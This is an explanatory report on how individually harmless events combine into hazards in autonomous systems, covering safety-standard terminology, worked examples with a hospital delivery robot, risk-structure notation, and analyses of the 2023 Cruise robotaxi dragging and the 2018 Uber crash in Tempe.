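# How harmless events combine into hazards: initiating and interacting events in the hazard analysis of autonomous systems

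## Hazards, events and conditions: the terms of the analysis

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which analysts work out, often before a system is built, which of its states could lead to injury or damage, how it could get into those states, and what would keep it out of them. The military, the chemical industry and the nuclear industry developed most of the classic techniques between the 1940s and the 1970s. Engineers now apply them, with changes, to driverless cars, delivery robots, crewless ships and other autonomous systems. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a method from the University of York, defines autonomous systems as those that can "take decisions free from direct human control".

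The simplest hazards have a single cause, such as a burst brake line that leaves a car unable to stop. Many of the harder cases with autonomous systems arise when everyday events that are harmless on their own coincide, or when one such event triggers the next. Analyzing these cases requires separate terms for the dangerous state, the events that lead to it, and any harm that follows. Engineers have several overlapping vocabularies for this, and the same word can mean different things in two standards that apply to the same car.

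### One street, one evening

Suppose an automated car is driving along a town street at 40 km/h, into a low sun. A delivery van stops at the kerb just before a pedestrian crossing. A woman walks round the front of the van and onto the crossing. Glare fills much of the camera image, and the software does not detect her. The car keeps its speed and hits her.

The collision is the accident, which some writers call a mishap. The van's stopping and the woman's first step onto the road are events. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines an event as an "occurrence at a point in time", and gives as examples a tree falling onto the street 50 metres ahead and a traffic light turning green. An action, such as switching on the hazard lights, is an event that some actor performs. The low sun is a lasting condition, present before the van arrived and still there afterwards. Events often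 leave conditions behind. The van stops in a moment but then blocks the view for ten minutes, and the blocked view is what matters to the woman.

From here on, a hazard is a state or set of conditions of a system that can lead to harm in some surroundings. In the example, the hazard is that the car is moving at speed and would not brake for a person ahead. On an empty street that state hurts nobody. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) discuss almost the same case in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*. They define the hazard as the possible collision with a pedestrian, but they also separate hazard from harm. In their account, the hazard stays latent until the vehicle behaves wrongly, for example by not slowing down properly, and a pedestrian is nearby. If nobody then controls the situation, the pedestrian is harmed. The probability of harm therefore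 depends on how often the sources of hazardous behaviour take effect, how long the vehicle spends in places where that behaviour could hurt someone, and how likely it is that someone can still intervene.

Hawkins and colleagues describe a hazardous scenario in a fixed form with three parts: what the system is doing, the relevant state of the environment, and the decision the system takes. In one of their examples, a car approaches a roundabout, a cyclist is on the roundabout to its right, and the car decides to enter. In another, an insulin pump is monitoring a patient, the patient's blood sugar rises, and the pump decides to keep the infusion rate as it is. In the street example, the car approaches a crossing, a pedestrian is on it, and the car keeps its speed. This description omits the glare because Hawkins and colleagues leave out what the system believed about its surroundings. They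 treat a false belief as a possible cause of the scenario rather than part of it.

Many documents use "hazardous event" for what this report calls a "hazardous scenario". "Hazardous event" comes from ISO 26262, the older standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, where it means a hazard combined with an operational situation. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, found the term ambiguous because "event" can mean either a point in time or a period. An engineer would expect a point in time, but Stolte and colleagues read the standard as meaning a period. To grade a danger, analysts need both a hazard and a situation that unfolds over time, so they switched to "hazardous scenario". ISO has since defined "event" as a point in time but kept "hazardous event", which remains in use alongside "hazardous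 scenario".

A "contributing factor" is any event or lasting condition without which the harm would have been less likely or less severe. It is the loosest of these terms and the most useful for analysing combinations. The sun, the van and the woman's step are all contributing factors, as would be a wet road that lengthened the car's braking distance. The vulnerability of the person in the way can also be a factor. Hawkins and colleagues point out that an indoor robot that would bruise an adult could break a small child's bones.

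### Events that start a sequence and events that change one

The term "initiating event" comes from nuclear safety, where it means the disturbance at the root of an event tree, such as a broken coolant pipe. The tree forks at each later point where a protective system either works or fails, so one initiating event can lead to many outcomes. Engineers at the UK Atomic Energy Authority worked this way from 1968 on the design of a 500-megawatt reactor. The name "event tree" came a few years later, in WASH-1400, an American study of reactor safety.

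An event is an initiating event because the analyst chooses to start from it, not because of anything in the event itself. An analyst of the street could begin with the van stopping and then ask whether anyone crosses, whether the camera detects them and whether the car brakes. Another could begin with the woman's step and treat the van as part of the background. Both event trees are legitimate, but an analyst who accepts only breakdowns as initiating events will draw neither, because nothing on that street broke down. This report therefore uses "initiating event" for events that need be neither failures nor dangerous on their own.

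The safety engineer Clifton Ericson uses a similar-sounding term, "initiating mechanism", for one of the three components of a hazard. The other two are a hazardous element and a target. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2018) applies this "hazard triangle" to road vehicles. In the paper's analysis, the hazardous element is the kinetic energy of the vehicle and the traffic around it, and the targets are vehicle occupants, cyclists and pedestrians. The initiating mechanism is either a malfunction or the operation of the vehicle outside its design limits, which includes driving in unsuitable weather. The triangle is useful because safety engineers can act on any of its sides. For example, they can limit a car to walking pace so that it has little kinetic energy, or fence a road to keep pedestrians off it.

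Ericson's mechanism and the nuclear engineers' initiating event are different parts of the sequence of events. The initiating event is where the analysis begins, perhaps long before anything looks dangerous. The mechanism is whatever turns the existing possibility of harm into an accident, and it may consist of several events. In the street example, the van's stopping could be the initiating event, while the mechanism is the car's driving on. The triangle also counts the target as part of the hazard, but under the definition adopted above, the hazard is a state of the car alone and the pedestrian belongs to the hazardous scenario.

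"Interacting event" has no settled definition, and ISO 21448's vocabulary does not include it. Hawkins and colleagues use "interactions" to mean those between the system and its surroundings, including terrain and people uninvolved in its task. Researchers who study systems of systems, such as a fleet of machines from different makers, use "interaction hazards" for hazards that emerge when the member systems act on one another. In this report, an interacting event is an event that changes the effect of another, either by occurring at the same time or by following from it. The van's arrival is an interacting event because, although it does not affect the woman directly, it prevents an approaching car from seeing her before she takes an ordinary step.

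### Hazards without any failure

For a long time the car industry's safety analysis centred on malfunctions inside the vehicle. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent. Analysts list these malfunctions, combine them with driving situations and rate each combination for severity, exposure (how often the situation occurs) and controllability (whether the people involved can still avert the harm). The ratings give a grade from A to D, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which determines how rigorously developers must work.

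In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) identify the underlying assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. This is reasonable for a brake or an airbag, since engineers know very well what such a device should do. The assumption does not hold for the car on the street. The camera delivered as good an image as it could against the sun, and the software processed that image as its developers had built it to.

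The failure-centred approach is also not well suited to coincidences. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require analysts to examine how the risks of unrelated hazards affect one another. Bagschik and colleagues, for example, generated a database of every combination of operating mode, malfunction and scene for their vehicle. In keeping with ISO 26262, they then removed all entries with more than one failure, or with a failure while the vehicle was outside its design limits. This early filter keeps the list short enough for experts to read, but it also discards many coincidences before anyone has looked at them.

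ISO 21448 supplements the older standard, ISO 26262. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but whose specification or abilities are inadequate. It is intended for functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to interpret the vehicle's surroundings, from driver assistance to full automation. ISO 26262 still covers faults in the electronics, and a separate standard covers attacks on the vehicle's security. Both safety standards address weather, other road users and foreseeable misuse.

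A functional insufficiency is a shortfall that leads to trouble only when something in the surroundings activates it. It can be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody told the developers about, or a limit of performance, such as a sensor's short range. A triggering condition is the circumstance in a scenario that activates the insufficiency. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The insufficiency is the system's weak classification, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle. On the town street, the insufficiency is the camera's poor handling of glare, and the trigger is the low sun. The camera has this weakness all day, and the sun shines on every car in town, so neither would seem dangerous by itself.

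A triggering condition may consist of several circumstances that build up gradually, and one accident may need more than one triggering condition. ISO describes a motorway assistance system in which the driver must keep watch and a second camera checks that they do. One condition causes the system to steer a wrong path, and another prevents the monitoring camera from noticing an inattentive driver. Harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver in the same scenario. ISO calls a functional insufficiency "multiple-point" if it leads to hazardous behaviour only in conjunction with insufficiencies in other elements.

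ISO separates functional insufficiencies from design faults because the remedies differ, though it grants that a functional insufficiency can be read as a design fault. Engineers guard against a failing chip with redundancy and self-tests. To deal with an unforeseen combination of sun, van and pedestrian, they have to find the situation first, and then change the function, restrict its use or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

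To restrict a system's use, developers must state its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which they designed it. These can concern place, time, weather or the vehicle's own state, such as its speed. A crude example of an ODD is "motorways, by day, below 60 km/h". The York group prefers the term "operational domain model". *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) explains this as a more general term for systems other than road vehicles. In the York guidance, the model covers the conditions in which developers can demonstrate that the system is acceptably safe, which is somewhat more demanding than having designed the system for those conditions.

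Deciding how finely to describe the domain is difficult. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose domain model lists "doors". If some doors are glass, a laser scanner may not detect them, so the model has to include the material. Yet each added attribute multiplies the combinations that analysts must consider, until the analysis becomes unmanageable. A domain description can also correctly list low sun, stopped vans and crossing pedestrians as individually acceptable without describing what happens when all of them are present.

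### What changes when nobody is driving

Drivers, pilots and plant operators have always dealt with odd coincidences, mostly without anyone recording it. A driver with the sun in her eyes and a van at the crossing slows down, though no rule requires it. McDermid and colleagues describe this as people filling in the details of a goal that nobody has fully specified, such as driving from York to London. An autonomous system has to decide those details itself. McDermid and colleagues model such a system as a loop in which it senses its surroundings, builds an understanding of them, decides and acts. The action changes the surroundings, which the system then senses again.

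Designers could once rely on an operator to handle the unexpected, but now the system itself must respond safely. Hawkins and colleagues therefore include the system's decision in the description of every hazardous scenario, as one of the events that combine. The decision need not look like a mistake. In one of their examples, a car at a roundabout wrongly determines that a cyclist is present and stops. Stopping is normally what one would want from a cautious car, but it can cause a rear-end collision if another vehicle is close behind. A decision to do nothing also counts, as with the insulin pump that leaves its rate unchanged.

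The limits of the ODD raise the same problem. Koopman and Widen note that designers have often relied on human judgement to keep a system within its limits. A pilot, for example, is supposed to avoid extreme weather. Without a pilot, the system by default has to recognise that it is about to leave its ODD, or that a sudden change has already put it outside, and respond acceptably.

However, the human operator is not a dependable safeguard in systems that still have one. ISO's motorway example depends on a driver who has stopped paying attention. McDermid and colleagues suspect that sharing control between human and machine may carry higher risks than full automation, because supervising a machine and taking over from it are hard to do well. Automation removes a possible but uncertain rescue that analysts could once count on to some degree.

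The controllability rating of ISO 26262 shows the loss most directly. Stolte and colleagues judge controllability to be generally very low for highly automated vehicles with passengers. Their own vehicle is an unmanned truck that follows a road-works vehicle along the hard shoulder of German motorways at no more than 12 km/h, to shield the workers from traffic. If it crossed the line into the nearest lane, only the drivers in that lane could prevent a crash. Stolte and colleagues therefore limited the truck's steering angle, so that it would enter the lane slowly enough for others to react. This lowered the requirement to stay behind the line from grade D, the strictest, to grade B, and the steering limit was graded D instead.

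## The ways in which harmless events combine

In the street example, the low sun and the stopped van caused no harm until a woman stepped onto the crossing while both were present. Such overlap is the simplest way harmless events combine. Events can also use up the same safety margin, trigger one another or share a cause. Engineers need to know which kind of combination they face because the remedies differ.

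### Losses of margin that add and losses that multiply

Consider an invented example, a delivery robot that travels along a hospital corridor at 1.5 m/s. When a person steps out in front of it, the robot takes 0.3 seconds to detect them and start braking, and then slows down at 1.5 m/s². Its stopping distance *d* is the distance it covers before braking plus the distance it covers while braking:

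*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. Under ordinary conditions, the stopping distance is 0.45 m plus 0.75 m, or 1.2 m. If the person appears 2.2 m ahead and stands still, the robot stops 1 m away from them.

Three everyday changes can reduce that one-metre margin. A wet floor halves the robot's deceleration to 0.75 m/s². Poor light slows detection, so the robot takes 0.8 seconds to react. When deliveries run late, the robot speeds up to 2 m/s, which its designers allow.

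| Conditions | Stopping distance | Person 2.2 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1.20 m | Robot stops in time |
| Wet floor | 1.95 m | Robot stops in time |
| Slow detection | 1.95 m | Robot stops in time |
| Higher speed | 1.93 m | Robot stops in time |
| Wet floor and slow detection | 2.70 m | Robot hits them at 0.87 m/s |
| Higher speed and slow detection | 2.93 m | Robot hits them at 1.48 m/s |
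| Wet floor and higher speed | 3.27 m | Robot hits them at 1.26 m/s |

An engineer who tests the changes one at a time will record three passes, yet every pair ends in a collision.

The wet floor and the slow detection add to the stopping distance independently. Water affects the braking part of the formula and slow detection affects the reaction part, so each adds 0.75 m whether or not the other is present. Either increase alone fits within the shared 1 m margin, but together they add 1.5 m and exceed it.

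Speed is different because it appears in both parts of the formula. On its own, the higher speed adds 0.73 m. Adding that to the 0.75 m for slow detection would give a stopping distance of 2.68 m, but the actual distance is 2.93 m. The other 0.25 m comes from the robot travelling half a metre per second faster during the extra half second of reaction time. Higher speed and a wet floor together add 0.58 m more than the sum of their separate effects, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed and water doubles it.

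If the person is 2.2 m away, it makes no difference to the verdict whether the losses add or multiply, since any two exceed the margin even if they only add. If the person appears at 2.8 m, the robot with a wet floor and slow detection stops 10 cm short. An analyst who had measured each loss separately and added them up would expect the other two pairs to stop at 2.68 m as well, and would clear them, but a robot with either pair would hit the person. Analysts can total separate losses and compare the sum with the margin when the losses add, but they have to calculate or test the pair itself when the losses multiply.

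Stopping distance is also a poor predictor of which collision is worst. The fast robot on the wet floor has the longest stopping distance, but when the person is 2.2 m away, it can brake for 1.6 m before reaching them. The fast robot with slow detection can brake for only 0.6 m, so it hits them harder.

### Coincidence in time

Sometimes events that are harmless separately are hazardous only because they overlap. *YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020) describes a factory cell in which a worker puts parts on a bench and a robot arm fetches them for welding. The worker and the robot both need to reach onto the bench, but not at the same time. An alarm that reacted to either one alone would go off in every work cycle, so the cell uses a light barrier and the robot's position to detect the overlap. The robot then stops, the cell signals the worker to step back, and work resumes once the worker has done so.

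An overlap does not have to end in an accident. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020), which also concerns a shared work cell, uses the term "latent cause" for one that still leaves enough time to prevent the accident. According to the paper, harm may follow if the hazard persists, further conditions hold and no safety measure takes effect in time. How long each event lasts therefore matters as well as how often it happens.

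Both quantities enter into a simple estimate of how often two independent events overlap. Let the events begin at rates of λ₁ and λ₂ per hour and last for τ₁ and τ₂ hours. The first event is then present for a fraction λ₁τ₁ of the time. Since the second begins λ₂ times an hour, it begins during the first λ₁λ₂τ₁ times an hour. An overlap can also start the other way round, with the first event beginning during the second, and this happens λ₁λ₂τ₂ times an hour. Adding the two gives:

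coincidence rate ≈ λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂)

The approximation works as long as each event is absent most of the time. Suppose the hospital robot meets a newly wet floor 0.01 times an hour and the floor stays wet for half an hour, while slow detection begins 0.001 times an hour and lasts six minutes. The two events then coincide about 0.01 × 0.001 × (0.5 + 0.1) times an hour, or six times in a million hours.

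A single robot running day and night would meet this combination about once in 19 years, but a fleet that runs a total of 10,000 hours a day would meet it about once in 17 days. Staff who had worked at one hospital for a decade could reasonably call it a freak event, while the manufacturer would have to deal with it regularly. The combination would cause a collision only if a person also stepped out too close to the robot.

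We can also use the formula to see which duration is more useful to shorten. Most of the overlaps happen because the floor stays wet for so long. If cleaners dried it after ten minutes instead of thirty, the rate would fall from 6 to about 2.7 per million hours. Shortening the periods of slow detection by the same proportion, from six minutes to two, would lower the rate only to about 5.3.

Three independent events coincide much less often, since the last has to begin while the other two are both present. Suppose the robot also speeds up once every 100 hours on average, for half an hour each time. The whole fleet would then encounter all three changes together about once every eight years.

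### Common causes

These estimates depend on the events being independent, which they often are not in practice. A common cause is one condition that makes several events more likely at once. In the hospital, a floor-washing machine could leave water that lengthens a passing robot's braking distance and throw a fine spray onto its camera that slows detection.

Slow detection sets in ten times a day across the fleet. If the washing machine makes half of those episodes start while the floor is wet, the combination occurs five times a day instead of once in 17 days. That is more than an eightyfold increase, although neither event has become more frequent or longer. A technician who logged wet floors and slow detections separately would miss the increase unless they compared when the events occurred.

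Low sun could be a common cause on the street from the earlier example. It dazzles the car's camera and the human driver behind, who is then slower to react if the car brakes hard. Both problems occur at the same time of day, on the same stretch of road, for every car heading in that direction.

A shared condition can also make events less likely to occur together. Heavy rain makes roads slippery but may keep people indoors. If it does, multiplying the separate rates will overstate how often a car meets a pedestrian on a wet road. Analysts who assume independence can overestimate or underestimate how often events coincide, but underestimates are the greater concern because they can hide a danger.

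### Events that follow from other events

One event can also cause the next. In *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019), water or oil on a robot hand's fingers makes its grip slippery, so holding a heavy object is more likely to go wrong. *RiskStructures* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and Woodcock, 2021) describes a similar chain in a car, where worn or otherwise degraded brakes eventually fail completely if nobody intervenes.

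In a log of incidents, a follow-on event can look like the result of a common cause, because in both cases two events occur together more often than by chance. An analyst can tell them apart by asking whether removing the first event would prevent the second. Drying the robot's fingers restores its grip, so the loss of grip is a follow-on event. The wet hospital floor and the spray on the camera have a common cause, since drying the floor doesn't clear the camera and only a change to the washing machine or its timetable would prevent both.

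Chains also give engineers time to act between one event and the next, which coincidences often do not. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest that a car with degraded brakes should pull over and halt while its brakes still have some effect. This is much harder after the brakes have failed.

In some combinations, the outcome depends on the order of events. An airbag that inflates in a collision reduces injuries. If it inflates without a collision while a person is driving, Gleirscher and colleagues expect the shock and distraction to make the driver more likely to lose control and crash. In automated driving, they expect such an inflation to cause shock injuries but probably no crash, because the person is not steering.

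The order of events can also matter for the invented hospital robot. Suppose it checks the floor only when it is about to speed up, and doesn't speed up if the floor is wet. If it encounters the water first, it stays at 1.5 m/s and can stop in 1.95 m. But if it speeds up first, it rolls onto the wet patch at 2 m/s and needs 3.27 m to stop. A test plan with a single entry for "wet floor, higher speed" could easily cover only the safe order. Some analysts therefore record minimal cut sequences, which are sets of events that lead to the accident when they occur in a particular order, with no unnecessary events included.

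### Protective responses that start the next sequence

A remedy is itself an event that can cause harm. In Gleirscher's example, water gets onto the fingers of a robot hand, and the object the hand is holding starts to slip. The robot detects the slip and grips harder, as its designers intended. The extra pressure may then damage the object.

A second safeguard could limit the pressure. Gleirscher and colleagues add one in their later version of the example, but they note that limiting the pressure prevents the robot from correcting a slippery grip. If the object is both heavy and fragile, there may be no pressure that satisfies both safeguards, and the robot then needs another option, such as putting the object down.

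Stopping a vehicle can cause similar trouble. Gleirscher (2017), in *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, considers a car that runs low on fuel during an automatic overtaking manoeuvre and makes an emergency stop. The stop deals with the fuel problem but may leave the car in a slow-moving situation that the analysis has not yet covered. Gleirscher also raises the possibility of cycles, in which each response to a danger creates another, and asks how engineers could minimise a vehicle's exposure to them.

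These sequences are easy to overlook in an ordinary hazard list because each entry tends to end with its remedy. For example, the analyst writes "slippery fingers: increase grip" and moves on to the next line. To discover that a tighter grip could break the object, the analyst has to treat the remedy as a new initiating event and ask what follows from it.

### Writing the relations down

Gleirscher and his co-authors developed risk structures to record how dangers depend on one another. The basic unit is the risk factor, which can stand for a fault, a hazard, an incident or an accident. Each factor's phase is inactive, active or mitigated. A failed brake, for instance, is active while the car is moving. It is mitigated once the car is safely at a repair shop, and becomes inactive again only after the repair. A risk state lists the phase of every factor at a given moment.

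Relations between factors restrict how one risk state can change into the next. These are the main ones, with examples from the papers:

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *f* causes *g* | When *f* becomes active, *g* becomes active too, unless *g* is already mitigated | A wet gripper surface causes a slippery grip |
| *f* requires *g* | *f* can be active only if *g* was active in the preceding state | A collision requires a near-collision |
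| *f* prevents *g* | While *f* is active, *g* cannot become active | A worker whose arm is on the bench with the robot's is not close to the welding spot |
| *f* prevents mitigation of *g* | While *f* is active, the remedy for *g* is unavailable | Failed brakes rule out braking in a near-collision |
| *f* excludes *g* | When *f* becomes active, it switches *g* off or makes it irrelevant | After a collision, the near-collision no longer matters |

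"Causes" describes a sufficient condition and "requires" a necessary one. An analyst can break a chain by removing a necessary condition, which stops whatever depends on it, but removing one sufficient cause may leave others in place. In the factory cell, for example, the robot can touch the worker only if at least one of three factors is active: both arms are on the bench, the worker is inside the guarded area, or the worker is close to the welding spot. Clearing the bench removes only the first of these factors.

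The relation in which one event blocks the remedy for another is perhaps the most useful for finding harmless events that combine. Failed brakes do no damage to a parked car, and a driver on an empty road might not notice them for a while. An obstacle ahead is routine for a car that can brake. A plain list would enter the two events separately, with braking as the remedy for the obstacle. Recording that brake failure removes this remedy draws attention to the combination before anyone has experienced it.

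Relations also reduce the number of combinations analysts have to examine. Gleirscher's 2017 driving model has ten factors, including bad weather, an inattentive driver and a sensor fault. If each factor could only be present or absent, there would be 1,024 combinations, but the model distinguishes more phases. From a safe starting state, it could reach 7,128 risk states through 51,984 transitions. Counting only the direct ways into an undesired event left 112 states and 372 transitions, which a team of engineers could plausibly work through.

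The relations between factors depend on the driving situation, however. In the same model, poor human driving causes near-collisions when a person operates the vehicle but not when the automation does. Analysts have to revise the relations for each situation, much as they have to reconsider the false airbag release when a person drives.

Risk structures are weaker at representing how severities add up. Each factor has a severity range for its consequences, and the basic rule combines active factors by taking the lowest and highest values among their ranges. If two factors each damage a different object with a severity of 5 to 10, the combined range is still 5 to 10. Gleirscher points out this problem in the 2019 paper and proposes a third factor that represents the two together and has the sum of their severities. This works only for combinations that the analyst has already recognised as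 worse than their parts.

Thresholds present a similar difficulty. An analyst can use the notation to state that an accident requires at least a certain number of factors from a list, for example that a collision with the hospital robot requires at least two of wet floor, slow detection and higher speed. That is correct for a person 2.2 m ahead. At 2.8 m, two factors are not always enough, because the robot still stops in time when the floor is wet and detection is slow. At 1.9 m, any one factor is enough. The analyst therefore has to calculate the stopping distance first, and the relation can only record the result for a given distance.

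A more serious risk is that a mistaken relation can remove a real danger from the analysis, since each added relation can only rule steps out. The 2017 model includes the rule that a near-collision requires an obstacle in the car's path. The rule seems sensible and eliminates many pointless combinations, but Gleirscher acknowledges that it also makes the model unsuitable for passive near-collisions, such as when another vehicle comes up too fast from behind while the car's own path is clear. Gleirscher suggests an extra factor to cover such cases, but an analyst would add it only after noticing that the rule had excluded them.

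## Combined causes in recorded incidents

Gleirscher's rule about near-collisions needed an exception because a danger can begin outside a vehicle's own path. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in the lane next to a Cruise robotaxi, and the impact threw her in front of it. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

Investigators documented this crash and a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, almost to the hundredth of a second. With that much detail, an analyst can identify which events were harmless alone and ask, at each step, what would have prevented the next.

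### Two injuries in San Francisco

The main record is Cruise (2024), a filing with California's utilities regulator. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how Cruise dealt with the authorities, and a technical analysis by the engineering consultants Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines from both. Time zero is when the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

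| Time in seconds | Event | Taken alone |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian steps onto a crosswalk against the signal, ahead of the robotaxi and of a Nissan in the lane to its left | Harmless if traffic lets her cross |
| −7.7 | The robotaxi's software predicts that she will cross its lane, and the car keeps accelerating | Harmless, since she leaves the lane in time |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the Nissan's lane | Harmless if the Nissan's driver brakes |
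| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking | Harmful |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | Harmful |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact | The impact is harmful, the wrong label is not |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | Harmless |
| 1.83 | The robotaxi starts to pull over and drags her about 6 m | Harmless with nobody underneath |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest | Harmless |

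The pedestrian's first step into the road is the natural choice for the initiating event. The interacting events are the oncoming traffic, which left her waiting in the road, and the Nissan driver's failure to brake, which led to the collision.

The robotaxi's acceleration looks harmless in the table because the car correctly predicted that the pedestrian would leave its lane before it arrived. It sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h during the 2.6 seconds she was in the lane. But the extra speed left the car less margin if anything sent her back. Koopman also points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, however sure they are that the pedestrian will be out of the way.

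About 4.8 seconds before impact, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. However, Exponent found that the software compared each path only with the robotaxi's planned route, so it did not plan for a collision between two other parties.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could still have avoided the woman after the Nissan hit her if it had sent a braking command 0.78 seconds before striking her, when she landed in the lane. It sent the command about half a second later. A human driver who waited until she landed to react would also have hit her, since Exponent puts human reaction time at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds even for a hazard the driver expects.

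Exponent also stated that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own deadline for braking. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.1 seconds before that deadline, and on Exponent's figures a car that began braking at any time in between should have stopped short of her. Koopman's argument about the physics is stronger. Whether designers should have expected a car to brake for a collision in the next lane is a separate question. Koopman thinks they should have, because nobody can predict where the person will end up.

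The dragging had different causes. After a collision, Cruise's software made either an emergency stop or a manoeuvre to the outermost lane, depending partly on which side of the car the impact was on. It determined the side from the tracks of nearby objects just before the impact. The car's body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar (laser scanners), which picked up only a raised leg. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and chose to pull over.

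Even then, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and looked for another.

Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor, but its description of the logic suggests that the movement needed both. The car would have made an emergency stop if it had recorded a frontal impact, and it would already have met the requirement for pulling over if its map had been correct. Neither error would usually hurt anyone. A mislabelled lane edge might make a car stop a few metres further along the street, and misidentifying the side of an impact matters little if the car then stays where it is.

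The software had repeatedly lost its classification of the pedestrian as a pedestrian, but Exponent concluded that this did not contribute to the choice of manoeuvre, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. Exponent also found no hardware failure or software fault. Koopman takes this as evidence that engineers must look for functional insufficiencies as well as defects.

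A longer pause would have broken the sequence regardless of the map. The robotaxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi* (Koopman, 2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian could have avoided the dragging entirely. Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers wanted to clear the lane quickly because the public had criticised earlier robotaxis for getting stuck in traffic. If so, the attempt to fix that problem led to the dragging.

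A monitor designed to detect vehicle malfunctions, not trapped pedestrians, ended the dragging. The trapped pedestrian resisted the car's motion, one rear wheel turned out of step with the others, and the monitor stopped the car. Without it, the robotaxi might have continued for up to 30 m.

### Withheld braking in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division was travelling through Tempe at 72 km/h, with an operator at the wheel to supervise it. Elaine Herzberg began pushing a bicycle across the road at a place with no crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It hit her at 63 km/h and killed her.

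Her stepping onto the road was the initiating event. The rest was mostly interactions between parts of the test programme, each of which had a reason.

According to *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022), the software in the fatal Uber self-driving car crash kept switching its label for the pedestrian between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and after each switch it could not use her earlier path to predict where she would go next. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the car treated her as a new object each time. The software also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. A single change of label would have interrupted tracking only briefly, but the repeated changes kept the software from building up the few seconds of history that would have shown a person walking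 steadily into the car's lane.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software classified her as a bicycle again and detected an emergency. One design rule then delayed any emergency action by a second, to check that the emergency was real and avoid needless hard braking. Another ruled out emergency braking when it could no longer prevent a crash, because Uber relied on the operator to take over in that situation.

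Each rule is defensible alone, at least in a test car with an alert human in it. But the delay leaves more emergencies in which braking can no longer prevent a crash, and the second rule withholds braking in exactly those cases. The software recognised this emergency so late that, under the two rules, the car would not brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact. It sounded an alarm for the operator 0.2 seconds before impact.

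The Volvo that Uber had converted came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were off whenever Uber's system was driving. IEEE Spectrum reports that this was because the Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

Only the operator was left to prevent the crash. The NTSB found that she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. This covers nearly the whole period in which the software was repeatedly reclassifying the pedestrian. Macrae reports that she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes, so such an overlap was not unlikely.

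The operator and the software were not independent safeguards either, because each uneventful lap made the operator a weaker backup. The NTSB regards long visual distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one in October 2017, and it rarely checked the video of the remaining one. The NTSB traced these decisions to Uber's inadequate safety culture, which was therefore a common cause of several weakened protections.

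Uber's risk assessment also had a gap concerning jaywalking pedestrians, even though the company trained its operators to look out for them and the operators met them regularly on the test routes. The software was not designed for jaywalkers and could not assign them a likely destination, as it could for people at a crosswalk. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from limitations it had reason to anticipate.

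According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This is the company's own claim about a situation it had already studied closely, so it is weaker evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation.

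A much smaller change might have prevented the collision. Macrae cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 64 cm to get clear of the car. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s, that takes just under half a second. The car would have arrived half a second later if its average speed had been about 8% lower after it first detected her.

### When a whole fleet stops

If the car had waited for a remote worker's approval, the pedestrian in San Francisco would probably have avoided her second injury. But waiting for approval can itself contribute to an incident when many cars need it at once.

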